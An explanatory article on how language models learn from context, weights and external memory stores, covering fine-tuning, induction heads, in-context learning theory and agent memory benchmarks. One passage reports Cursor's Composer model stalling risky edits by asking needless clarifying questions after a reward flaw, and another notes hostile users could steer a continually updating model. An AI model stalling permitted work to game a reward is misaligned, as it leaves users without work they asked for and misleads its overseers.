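# In-Context Learning and Durable Learning in AI Systems: Memory, Plasticity and Safety

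## Where a language model can keep what it learns

A large language model is a program that generates text one piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on one, as are agents that write software or operate other programs with little supervision. A model's behaviour can still change after developers train and release it. A user's correction early in a conversation alters the answers that follow, and some products carry notes from one conversation to the next. Researchers call the first kind of improvement in-context learning, because it comes from the context window, the text that the model can use at once. Durable adaptation is a change in what a system knows, can do or tends to do that outlasts the conversation that caused it. Continual learning means learning from a sequence of experiences while keeping the results of earlier ones. Where a system stores a change largely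 determines how long the change lasts and how easily a person can find and undo it.

### Weights, and how training sets them

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The computation runs on the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds (billions of them in a large model), and training is the adjustment of those numbers. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the model works through an enormous body of text while the training program scores its predictions. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of continual learning for language models, give the usual score, or loss:

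L = −(1/T) Σ log P(w_t | w_1, …, w_{t−1})

T is the number of tokens in the text, and P is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss on a token is about 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if the model gave it 0.01. This is the loss for next-token prediction, and most of what a model knows about grammar, history or programming comes from training on it.

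Gradient descent lowers the loss by adjusting the weights. For each weight, the training program uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change would reduce the loss. It moves all the weights a short step in those directions, then repeats with fresh text. The weights have no separate slot for each fact, so a step that improves one prediction can make others worse. This is the origin of catastrophic forgetting, a severe loss of earlier knowledge or skill after training on something new.

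Fine-tuning continues the same procedure on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs an instruction with the response the developer wants, and the loss measures how improbable that response is under the model. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. The developer replaces a large weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices, and trains only B and A. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the thin matrices have width 8, the developer trains 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly.

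In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts, so it needs no example answers to copy. A test suite, a person, or a second model trained on people's preferences scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. GRPO, a widely used variant, samples several attempts at the same task and credits each by how its score compares with the others. Researchers call training "on-policy" when the attempts come from the current version of the model rather than an older version or another system.

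In distillation a student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities over possible outputs, which carry more information than a single correct answer. The teacher can be the same model with extra material in front of it, such as worked demonstrations, while the student sees only the bare question; this is self-distillation. The measure of the gap between the two is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

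D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

The sum runs over possible outputs y. The divergence is zero when p and q are identical, and it grows when q gives little probability to outputs that p makes likely. If there are two possible outputs, and p gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while q gives each 0.5, then D(p‖q) is about 0.37. Exchanging p and q gives about 0.51, so the order matters. Distillation treats the divergence from the teacher as a loss to minimise. In reinforcement learning, developers often penalise or limit the divergence to keep the new model close to an earlier version of itself.

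### Why the weights normally stay fixed after release

All of these methods could in principle keep running after release, but developers normally stop them. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* commits the company not to change the weights of a released model. Each identifier points to one fixed version, and an improved version ships under a new identifier. The model's behaviour may still occasionally differ slightly, because the request routing, safety filters and sampling code around it can change.

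Forgetting is one reason developers freeze a model's weights. *Teaching AI to learn*, a news article in Transformer, adds that hostile users could steer a model that updated on every piece of feedback, and that even well-meaning users would probably erase some of its initial training over enough updates. Developers can avoid forgetting by retraining on the old data along with the new, but this is slow and costly. Knowledge in weights is also hard to manage. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a user's birthday, which would be hard to locate in the weights. It cites the difficulty of auditing and deleting such knowledge as a reason why most deployed agents keep it in readable stores outside the model. Safety testing also depends on the freeze, because results for the release version apply to millions of users only if they all use that version.

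There are exceptions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor, describes how the code-editor company trains its Composer coding model on users' reactions. The company turns these reactions into reward signals, uses them to adjust all of the model's weights, checks the new version against a set of evaluations and deploys it. The cycle takes about five hours. Every user routed to the new version gets behaviour that other people's reactions helped to shape.

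### Two routes from experience to behaviour

A compact notation keeps the possibilities apart. Write a model's behaviour as a policy, the term in reinforcement learning for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions:

π_θ(y | c, x)

This is the probability of output y, given a new input x and a context c, for a model with weights θ. The context c holds everything else in the window, including the developer's instructions, the earlier conversation, and any notes or documents that the surrounding software has fetched. For a given x, the distribution over outputs can change only if θ or c changes, so past experience can affect later behaviour only through the weights or the context. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) sorts adaptation methods the same way, by whether they change θ or c.

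External memory, meaning records outside the weights that a system writes and later reads back, affects the model only by supplying c. A file of lessons on a disk has no effect until some program loads the relevant lines into the window. *Memento-Skills* (2026) describes a working agent that retrieves a skill from a library, carries it out with a fixed model, and rewrites the library entry based on the result. The agent's behaviour can change a great deal over months of use while θ stays fixed.

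The notation describes only the model, not the software around it. A developer can change what the whole system does by adding a search tool or a filter that blocks certain commands. Such changes either put different text into c or act on y after the model produces it.

### The four levels

In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (2026), Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues classify systems by what changes when a system learns from experience. The classification supports their proposal to test how a system develops over time instead of testing one snapshot.

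| Level | What changes | How long the change lasts | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen system | Nothing | No adaptation | All users get the same behaviour |
| In-context | Text in the context window | Until the session ends | Normally one user |
| Storage-based | Records in an external store | Across sessions | One user, or many through a shared store |
| Parameter-based | Weights, or the structure of the agent itself | Across sessions | One user, or many through a shared model |

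A session here is one continuous use of a context window. Formally, the state z contains everything that experience can alter: earlier inputs and outputs, memories, weights and system settings. The system draws each output from p(· | z, x), where x is the current input. In a frozen system, z never changes. In other systems z can change, so the same question can produce different answers on different days or for different people. One system can also combine several levels, as a coding agent does when it both follows the conversation and keeps notes.

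Most writers call a model "frozen" when its weights stay fixed. Pacchiardi and colleagues also require a frozen system to treat every query as independent. By their definition, an ordinary chatbot with fixed weights is not frozen, because it adapts within the conversation.

The scheme excludes one-off fine-tuning by a user and new releases from a developer because neither is a continuous, autonomous response to experience. Cursor's loop is harder to classify. Each new Composer is a release that has passed a round of tests, but the model changes several times a day based on users' reactions. The loop seems closer to parameter-based learning with a shared model than to the occasional release of a new version.

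### One correction at each level

Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to run the tests in a repository. The assistant tries `pytest`, the usual command for Python projects, but the command fails. The programmer explains that this repository needs `./dev check --serial`.

A frozen system does not keep the explanation. The next request to run the tests comes without it, so the assistant tries `pytest` again.

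With in-context learning, the explanation stays in c, so an hour later in the same session the assistant runs the right command. The next morning the programmer opens a new session, the window holds nothing from the day before, and the assistant runs `pytest` again. The correction can also be lost within a session, because coding agents compact a conversation into a shorter version when it grows too long. Anthropic warns in its Claude Code documentation that instructions given only in conversation may not survive this.

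Storage lets information carry over from one session to the next. Claude Code stores information in instruction files that people write, commonly to record build and test commands, and in notes that the agent writes after corrections. When a session opens, the software loads the project's main instruction file and the index of the agent's notes. The assistant now starts the new session with the command in c and uses it immediately, with the same weights.

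A colleague who opens the repository on another computer may not have the correction. The agent's own notes are local to the first machine, but the project's instruction file can be shared with the whole team along with the code. Without the note, the colleague's assistant starts where the first one did. It may work out the command by reading the repository's build scripts, but the next session without a note will have to do so again. The assistant may also fail to follow a note it has. Anthropic describes these files as context, not enforced configuration, and directs users who need a command to run without fail to a separate mechanism that executes it automatically.

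Parameter-based learning would be visible in the session without the note. Suppose training on the correction has changed the weights from θ to θ′. If the training worked, the model now favours `./dev check --serial` for this repository even with an empty context. It might also favour the command in repositories where it doesn't exist, since gradient descent does not confine the lesson to one project. When the team later renames the command, they can't update what the model learned by editing a line of text.

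### Distinctions that often run together

What a model learns can last longer as text than as a change to its weights. In the coding example, a line in an instruction file can remain after the model that first read it has been replaced. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight ways of updating one model, Qwen3-8B, over a sequence of tasks, and records what each carries from one task to the next. Two carry only text, either an evolving prompt or a playbook of lessons, while ordinary fine-tuning carries the full set of weights. In-place TTT (test-time training) adjusts weights while the model processes an input and resets them before the next input, so it carries nothing forward. *Always-On Agents* (2026) likewise describes test-time training as adaptation without a permanent commitment.

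Text can be temporary, as in a conversation, or lasting, as in a file, and so can changes to weights. In-place TTT does not fit neatly into any of the four levels, because the parameter-based level is meant for changes that persist across sessions. What a method changes and how long the change lasts are therefore worth considering separately.

Facts and procedures can both be kept in notes or in weights, though people also tend to divide knowledge and capability by location, with facts in notes and skills in weights. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that developers of the earliest deployed language models identified capability almost entirely with the weights, and only later moved some of it outside them. The test command is a fact, and a model can hold it in a note or, after fine-tuning, in its weights. A procedure for diagnosing failed builds is closer to a skill, and an agent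 can read it from a file. Whether reading the procedure makes the agent as good as training would has to be tested, and the answer probably differs from skill to skill.

Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish factual knowledge and capabilities from propensities, which are what a system tends to do, such as how often it refuses requests or how honest it is. Propensities can shift without any new fact or skill. At one point in Cursor's training loop, the reward included no penalty for code that Composer had not written, and the model began putting off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Jackson and colleagues noticed through monitoring that the rate of edits was falling, and changed the reward. A line in an instruction file telling an agent to ask before every edit might produce much the same habit, but anyone who opened the file could see its source.

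## Learning inside the context window

A model's weights do not change when it learns from its context, so a correction or a worked example can take effect only through the computation that produces the answer. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) called this in-context learning and tested it on more than two dozen datasets using GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. They gave the model an instruction, usually some solved examples, and then a new case to complete. Its context window held 2,048 tokens, typically enough for 10 to 100 examples.

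GPT-3 scored 64.3% on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA when given only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. The last score was the highest reported at the time for answering without reference documents, even counting models fine-tuned for the task. Examples helped large models more than small ones. GPT-3 still did poorly on some tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, even when given examples.

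The trivia examples could show GPT-3 what kind of question to expect and how to phrase a reply, but they couldn't supply the answers, since each question is about something different. Those facts came from pre-training. Other tests were more demanding, such as using an invented word in a sentence after seeing a single definition. Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 was learning new tasks in these cases or recognising patterns it had seen in training. Much of the later work on mechanisms bears on that question.

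### Attention and induction heads

GPT-3 and most later large language models are transformers. A transformer holds a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in the window and updates these vectors layer by layer. Each layer has a feed-forward network, which updates each vector separately, and an attention component, which moves information between positions, so earlier text can influence the next token only through attention.

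Attention consists of many heads working side by side. Each head computes a query, a key and a value from every token's vector. To update the position with query q, it compares q with the key k_i of each position so far, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and mixes the values v_i in those proportions:

output = Σ a_i v_i, where a_i = exp(q·k_i) / Σ_j exp(q·k_j)

The softmax function converts the scores to weights. Real models first divide the scores by a constant. Positions whose keys closely match the query contribute most of the output.

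Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, traced one kind of in-context learning to a pair of heads in different layers. Suppose a document introduces a person called Ilse Varnhagen, and later the name "Ilse" comes up again. Treating each name as one token, the pair works as follows:

1. In an earlier layer, a head at the position of "Varnhagen" attends to the position just before it and copies over the information that the previous token was "Ilse".
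2. In a later layer, the second "Ilse" produces a query that matches any position whose previous token was "Ilse". The match is "Varnhagen".
3. The later head copies "Varnhagen" to the current position, which makes it more probable as the next token.

The later head is the induction head. The procedure works for names that never occurred in training because it relies on a match between positions, not a stored list of word pairs. It needs two layers. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that "Varnhagen" and the second "Ilse" initially share no information, so a single layer has nothing to match.

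Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 during a short period early in training, when induction heads also formed. A difference of 0.4 means the model gives the correct token roughly 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th. One-layer models developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning.

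That is only a correlation, so Olsson and colleagues also intervened. They altered the architecture so that each key could include information from the preceding token, which removes the need for a second layer. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning. In small models built only from attention, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. They did not run the removal experiment on their largest models, where they relied mainly on correlations and on examples, such as heads in a 13-billion-weight model that copy random sequences but also match words across English, French and German. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) adds some support. In OPT-66B, which has 66 billion weights, the heads that mattered most when the prompt included examples were generally better at this kind of matching than those that mattered without examples.

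Induction heads therefore contribute to in-context learning in large models, but how much they contribute is unclear. They can also cause errors. After induction heads formed, models became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" in a passage where "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

### Gradient descent on the examples

Matching and copying don't obviously explain how a model could work out a numerical rule from examples and apply it to a new input. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues proposed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022) that attention layers can perform gradient descent on the examples in the window while the model's own weights stay fixed.

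Take examples (x_i, y_i) and a linear rule y = w·x. The squared-error loss is

L(w) = ½ Σ (w·x_i − y_i)²

and its gradient is Σ (w·x_i − y_i) x_i. At w = 0 the gradient is −Σ y_i x_i, so one step of size η gives w = η Σ y_i x_i. For a new input x_q, the prediction is then

w·x_q = η Σ y_i (x_i·x_q)

Linear attention skips the softmax and uses the raw dot products as weights. It computes the right-hand side when the query is x_q, the keys are the x_i, the values are the y_i, and η scales the result. It therefore gives the prediction of a linear model after one training step, without computing w.

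Suppose the examples are (1,0)→2 and (0,1)→3, the new input is (1,1), and η = 1. Both dot products are 1, so attention returns 2 + 3 = 5. Gradient descent gives w = (2,3), which also predicts 5. (Von Oswald and colleagues average the loss over the examples, so with two examples η would have to be 2 to give the same answer.)

One step is enough here only because the two inputs are perpendicular and have length one. If the second example is (1,1)→5 instead, the same rule still fits, but one step gives w = (7,5) and a prediction of 12 for (1,1). Smaller, repeated steps would converge on the right answer, and a stack of attention layers can perform one step per layer.

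The equations show that attention could work this way. To test whether training produces this behavior, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear-attention layer on random regression problems, most with ten examples and each with a freshly drawn rule. On 10,000 new problems, its predictions almost exactly matched those of a layer whose weights they had set by hand to perform gradient descent. On inputs outside the training range, both layers' predictions got worse in the same way.

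The match with gradient descent weakens as the models get closer to ordinary transformers. Transformers with several layers did better than the same number of plain gradient-descent steps, and von Oswald and colleagues had to add a correction to gradient descent to reproduce the models' results. Restoring the softmax also weakened the match. The researchers say their findings are limited to small transformers and simple regression problems, and they expect gradient descent to explain at most part of how larger models learn in context.

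Researchers disagree about which algorithm transformers learn, even for linear regression. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that they learn a second-order method, which uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. In the example that gradient descent got wrong, a full second-order step would go straight to w = (2,3). Ordinary prose is harder to analyse than regression because it doesn't come as pairs of inputs and targets with an agreed loss. The evidence supports the claim that transformers trained on regression learn something close to gradient descent, but it is much too weak to show that a chatbot does the same when it reads a prompt.

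The regression result has some bearing on "mesa-optimisation", the AI safety term for training that produces a network which itself runs an optimisation process. Von Oswald and colleagues found a concrete case, although their network only minimises the error on a handful of examples. Olsson and colleagues raise the more immediate concern that in-context learning makes a model's behaviour harder to anticipate after a long context.

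### Choosing among known tasks

Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues proposed a rival account in *An Explanation of In-Context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, published in 2022. On this view, the model has already met many kinds of task in pre-training, and the examples are evidence about which one it now faces. In symbols:

p(y | x, C) = Σ_τ p(y | x, τ) p(τ | C)

Here C is the context and τ ranges over the tasks. The model's answer is a mixture of the answers for each task, weighted by the task's probability given the examples.

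Suppose a model has to infer from examples whether the task is to double a number or square it, and starts by giving doubling a probability of 0.9 and squaring 0.1. The example 2→4 fits both tasks, so the probabilities don't change. If the next example, 3→9, would appear 99% of the time when the task is squaring and 1% of the time, by mistake, when it is doubling, the probability of squaring rises to about 0.92. Given 4, the model now favours 16 over 8, although it has learned nothing new about arithmetic.

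*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence on whether models learn from the examples in a prompt or mainly use them to identify the task. Min and colleagues found that replacing the answers in the examples with random ones did not greatly reduce performance, as one would expect if the examples mainly identify the task. Wei and colleagues later found that the result depends on model size, and that larger models start to learn from switched labels. Work by Raventós and colleagues suggests that genuine in-context learning depends on how diverse the pre-training data was.

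The Bayesian and gradient-descent accounts conflict less than they seem to. Bayes' rule specifies what a learner should predict, and gradient descent is a way to compute predictions. In linear regression with a normal prior over w, the Bayesian prediction comes from solving a least-squares problem, which gradient descent can do. If τ can be any linear rule, choosing the right one can mean finding a rule that never appeared in training. The disagreement is over how wide a range of tasks a language model can choose from.

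### Context as a temporary change to the weights

Dherin and colleagues also prove a result of their own, which holds for any prompt. Write A(C,x) for the output of attention at token x when context C is present, and A(x) for the output without it. Let W be the first weight matrix of the feed-forward network that comes next. The result is that removing the context and changing W gives exactly the same output:

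W·A(C,x) = (W + ΔW)·A(x)

ΔW = W(A(C,x) − A(x))A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

Multiplying ΔW by A(x) confirms this. A(x)ᵀA(x) equals ‖A(x)‖² and cancels the denominator, which leaves W(A(C,x) − A(x)), exactly the difference the context made. ΔW is a column vector times a row vector, like a rank-one LoRA adapter. A full transformer also needs a small additional correction in each layer. In a 10-layer transformer trained on linear regression, Dherin and colleagues found that the outputs with context matched the outputs with altered weights to about one part in a million.

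A small example shows how this differs from training. Suppose W is the 2-by-2 identity matrix and the context changes the attention output for x from (1,0) to (1,2). The formula gives a ΔW whose only non-zero entry is a 2 in the lower left corner, and W + ΔW maps (1,0) to (1,2). But W + ΔW leaves the attention output of another input, A(x′) = (0,1), unchanged, so if the context should also affect x′, then x′ needs its own ΔW. Fine-tuning produces one new set of weights for all inputs, whereas context corresponds to a different weight change for each token.

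In simple cases, a single fixed change can still approximate the separate changes for different inputs. Dherin and colleagues fitted a fixed change to the separate changes for up to 100 inputs in a one-layer transformer trained on linear regression. Fitting it to more inputs made it more accurate on new ones.

The formula doesn't prove that in-context learning is "real" learning. The model never computes ΔW, and nothing remains of it afterwards. The formula also holds for a network with random weights, which has learned nothing and can't make sensible use of a prompt. Dherin and colleagues also write the successive changes as steps of gradient descent, but they acknowledge that one can write any series of additive changes that way. Their comparison of in-context learning with fine-tuning on the same regression examples is better evidence, because both reduced the error at a similar rate and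 their weight changes pointed in similar directions.

Whether in-context learning counts as learning depends partly on the definition. In the regression experiments, each problem used a newly drawn rule, so the model could not have recalled the answer. It improved because of what it had just read, which is learning in the ordinary sense, although it had acquired the method during training. If learning must leave a lasting change in the learner, in-context learning does not qualify.

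### How well each route generalises

Models can sometimes use information more flexibly when it is in the context window than when they learned it through fine-tuning. Berglund and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on statements such as "B's mother is A" could not identify A's son, a failure they called the reversal curse. Models can usually answer such questions when the statement is in the context window.

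*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning with in-context learning on the same facts. The researchers either fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a dataset or put the dataset in its context window, then tested it on statements that followed from the facts. The facts were fictional and mostly used nonsense words, so the model couldn't already know the answers.

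| Dataset | What the model received | What it had to infer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional celebrities | 3,600 examples linking names to descriptions | A name from a description, having seen that person only name-first | Near-perfect from context, near zero after fine-tuning |
| Nonsense comparisons | 100 comparisons, each repeated in 10 examples | The same comparison in reverse | Context better, by a smaller margin |
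| Nonsense syllogisms | 69 pairs of statements | The conclusion | Context much better, fine-tuning above chance |
| Nonsense encyclopaedia | 2,200 short documents about 110 categories | Reversals, deductions, and facts about barely mentioned categories | Context moderately better, but hardly at all on the barely mentioned categories |

The near-zero score on the celebrities is worse than guessing, since there were four names to choose from. The fine-tuned model always chose names that had appeared as answers in training, whatever the description. On the encyclopaedia, fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model reached these answers through related facts. A model that has learned that eagles have wings may connect eagles with birds, even if its training data stated the relation between them only in the other direction.

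Fine-tuning did better than in-context learning on some tests with the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, including syllogisms. Lampinen and colleagues also tested both methods on an invented procedure for transforming mathematical expressions. In-context learning did better when there were few examples, but adding more barely changed its performance, while fine-tuning improved.

They also made fine-tuning generalise better by having a language model read the facts in context and write out rephrasings, reversals and other consequences, which they added to the training data. The fine-tuned model then did about as well as in-context learning on the celebrities and often better on the encyclopaedia. A model's weights can evidently support these inferences, but training on the facts alone does not reliably produce them.

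Reading a set of facts is therefore not equivalent to fine-tuning on them, which counts against the strongest version of the gradient-descent account. The result is consistent with von Oswald's version, in which gradient descent applies to a small model of the examples and not to the transformer's own weights. The size of the gap between reading and fine-tuning may differ in current systems, because Lampinen and colleagues tested only Gemini 1.5 models, which are now several generations old. They note, though, that other researchers had seen both the reversal curse and successful in-context reversals in several models.

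### What a long context costs

To produce each new token, a transformer needs the keys and values of all the earlier ones. The software keeps them in memory, in the key-value cache, to avoid computing them again. The size of the cache in bytes is

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

where the 2 accounts for one key and one value. GPT-3 has 96 layers, each with 96 heads of 128 numbers. At two bytes per number, every token takes up about 4.7 megabytes, and a full window of 2,048 tokens takes about 9.7 gigabytes. A million tokens would take 4.7 terabytes for a single conversation. Many newer models reduce this by sharing keys and values between heads. With 8 sets per layer instead of 96, the million-token cache would shrink to about 390 gigabytes.

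Computation grows faster than memory as the text gets longer. In standard attention, each token is compared with all those before it, so n tokens require about n²/2 comparisons per head in every layer. A million tokens is about 490 times GPT-3's window but requires roughly 240,000 times as many comparisons. Feed-forward computation grows only in proportion to length, so total computation rises less steeply than the number of comparisons, particularly for shorter texts.

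Context windows have nevertheless grown. GPT-3's held 2,048 tokens in 2020, and by 2024 Google said Gemini 1.5 could work with millions. But a model that can take in more tokens doesn't necessarily use them well. Lampinen and colleagues put only an eighth of the documents from their largest datasets into Gemini 1.5 Flash's context, partly because the documents were repetitive and partly because longer contexts caused interference. Content mattered too, since accuracy from context fell considerably when they replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words.

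Performance in long contexts was still a problem in 2026. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who suggests that quality may drop when developers train a model on short contexts and then let people use longer ones. If so, training on longer contexts should help, although attention makes that require much more computation. It would help less with interference between similar pieces of information, which could remain even at lengths the model had trained on.

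Patel considers whether a model might never need to update its weights if its context window could hold six months of experience, which is how long people often say new employees take to become useful. He doubts this will work, because the cache would have to keep growing as the model learned from more users. As a rough estimate, one assistant that processed 100,000 tokens on each of 125 working days would accumulate 12.5 million tokens, which would take up about 4.9 terabytes with the smaller of the two caches above.

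Patel also argues that people generalise better because they compress what they learn. Lampinen's experiments complicate this claim because models often generalised worse after ordinary fine-tuning, which puts facts into the weights, than with the full text in the context window. The text a model writes before training seems to matter as much for generalisation as the compression does.

A model can benefit substantially from experience even if its context window holds much less than six months of it. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026), replaying an agent's past attempts in a limited context raised its average success rate from 28.8% to 49.4%. But the context can't hold every old and new experience, so the system needs a way to choose which to keep.

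## Memory kept as text outside the model

An agent that can't keep all its experience in the context window can write some of it to a store and read parts back later. Most systems that do this repeat the same loop:

1. The agent attempts a task, such as finding a customer's order on a shop's website.
2. Feedback arrives, perhaps as an error message, a test result, a user's correction or the verdict of a second model that reads the attempt.
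3. A language model, often the agent's own, condenses the attempt and the feedback into a record.
4. The surrounding software saves the record.
5. When a new task comes in, the software searches the store for a few records that look relevant.
6. It puts them into the context window with the task, and the agent starts work.

The output for a new task x is then

y = π_θ([x; M(x)])

M(x) is the text that the software retrieved for task x, and the square brackets join the two in one prompt. Since the model's weights θ stay fixed, the agent can improve only if the retrieved text improves, which a larger store does not guarantee. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) counts changes to a store as continual learning only if they stay usable, improve later behaviour and avoid needless damage to abilities that are still useful.

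A lesson kept as text helps only if it is recorded, found and applied. If it gets into a record 90% of the time, the search finds that record 80% of the time, and the agent then applies it 90% of the time, the agent uses the lesson in only about 65% of the tasks where it would help.

### What goes into the store

The simplest record is a raw transcript of everything the agent saw and did, but the transcript of a single long task can take up much of a context window.

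In compaction, the model summarises a conversation that is nearing the limit of its context window, and the software continues with the summary in place of the full text. Anything the summary omits can't affect the rest of the session unless the software has kept the original where the agent can search it. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an online essay, argues that compaction and long-term memory are functionally the same, since in both cases a model compresses information for a later instance of itself. Long-term memory seems harder, though, because the model doesn't know which tasks its notes will have to help with, whereas during compaction it knows the current task.

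Chat products mostly store facts about the user, such as a preference for replies in German. OpenAI introduced saved memories in ChatGPT in 2024, and in April 2025 it let the chatbot draw on past conversations as well. At that time, ChatGPT stored a saved memory separately from the conversation that produced it, so a user who wanted it to forget something had to delete both. Early versions often saved irrelevant facts. Models also differ in how well they ignore notes that don't apply. In one essay's example, Claude ignored a stray note about apples, while Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, always mentioned it.

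Agents that carry out tasks can also store strategies, which describe how to do a kind of task. Researchers have worked mostly on strategies because they might help with tasks the agent has never seen.

### From attempts to strategies

*Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that extracts routines from its own successes on websites. After each task, a model judges whether the attempt worked. If so, a model turns the attempt into one or more workflows, each with a short description and a series of steps. Each step records the state of the page, the reasoning and the action. The model is told to use general wording, so "dry cat food" becomes a placeholder for any product. Workflows can build on one another. On a map site, the agent first learned to find a place by its name, and later used those steps as the start of a workflow for finding a place's zip code.

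Using GPT-4, the agent completed 35.5% of the 812 web tasks in WebArena. The best earlier agent that worked without human-written workflows completed 23.5%, and a version of that agent that saw pages in the same format as the new one completed 15.0%. Many WebArena tasks are variations on a template, which could exaggerate the benefit of memory. With only one task per template, the new agent still completed 33.2%, compared with 20.5% for the earlier agent.

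The advantage shrank with newer models. Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, ran Agent Workflow Memory on most of WebArena, where it added 3.6 percentage points with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.9 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it did 0.9 points worse than no memory.

ReasoningBank learns from failures as well as successes. It writes up to three items per attempt, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of advice. For a new task, it converts the task's wording into a vector, compares it with the vectors of past tasks, and by default retrieves only the items from the most similar one. ReasoningBank raised success on WebArena by 8.3 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 7.2 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.6 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the shopping tasks, Flash scored 39.0% without memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes only, and 49.7% with lessons from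 failures too.

The model judges its own attempts because the agent has no answer key. On the shopping tasks, its judgments were correct 72.7% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges of varying accuracy and found that accuracy between 70% and 90% made little difference. Perhaps advice drawn from a misjudged attempt is often still sensible.

*Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), or ACE, keeps all its advice in one playbook. A Generator attempts the task, a Reflector analyses what happened, and a Curator edits the playbook. *DeepEdu-F* (2026), which builds on ACE, writes the update as

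P_{t+1} = Apply(P_t, Δ_t), φ_{t+1} = φ_t

P is the playbook, Δ is the set of edits, and φ stands for the fixed weights. The Curator's instructions are to add only what is missing and never to regenerate the whole playbook. This is meant to prevent what *RIZZ* (2026) describes as context collapse, in which repeated rewriting loses useful detail. However, it also makes the playbook longer. *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026) reports that ACE's released code adds entries without effective pruning, and its experiments had to cap the playbook at 100 entries.

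How much ACE helps seems to depend on the feedback it gets. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested it on AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps. Qwen3.5-27B completed 66% of tasks without memory, 76% with an ACE playbook built from correct solutions, and 65% with a playbook built without them. GPT-5-Mini fell from 14% to 10% even with a playbook built from correct solutions. With logs of past attempts instead of a playbook, Qwen3.5-27B completed 73% of tasks and GPT-5-Mini completed 23%.

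### Raw history against curated notes

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches directly. Each of its six tasks is a series of problems with hidden regularities that a system can discover only by working through the problems. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with cryptic table names, where electronics prices are in cents and all others are in dollars. The agent earns more reward if it uses fewer queries. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the agent has learned becomes false.

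A strong model could score well on such a task without learning anything. The researchers therefore also ran each system with no access to earlier problems, and measured the gain from experience as

gain = (r_with − r_without) / (r_max − r_without)

where r is the average reward. If a system scores 0.40 without its history and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, it has captured 25% of the available improvement. That is about what the best system managed.

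| What the system kept | Model | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.4 |
| History with compaction (Claude Code) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.6 |
| Notepad that the model rewrites | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.5 |
| Extracted memories with search (Mem0) | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.3 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.4 |
| History with compaction (Codex) | GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | $27.2 |
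| ACE playbook | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.8 |
| Notepad that the model rewrites | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.3 |
| Notepad that the model rewrites | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4% | $13.3 |
| Full history | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | $15.2 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history outperforms dedicated memory systems. This fits the Claude results, but Mem0 matched the full history with GPT-5.4, and the notepad did better with Gemini. Many of the smaller differences are within the margin of error. The benchmark also favours full histories because most of its series contain only tens of problems, whereas an agent that worked for a year would have to leave some of its history out.

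Some failures had little to do with storage. On the database task, systems often kept early mistaken beliefs even after feedback showed their answers were wrong. On a task about epidemiological studies, even the best system did hardly better with its history than without it, and it seemed to learn spurious correlations instead of the real pattern.

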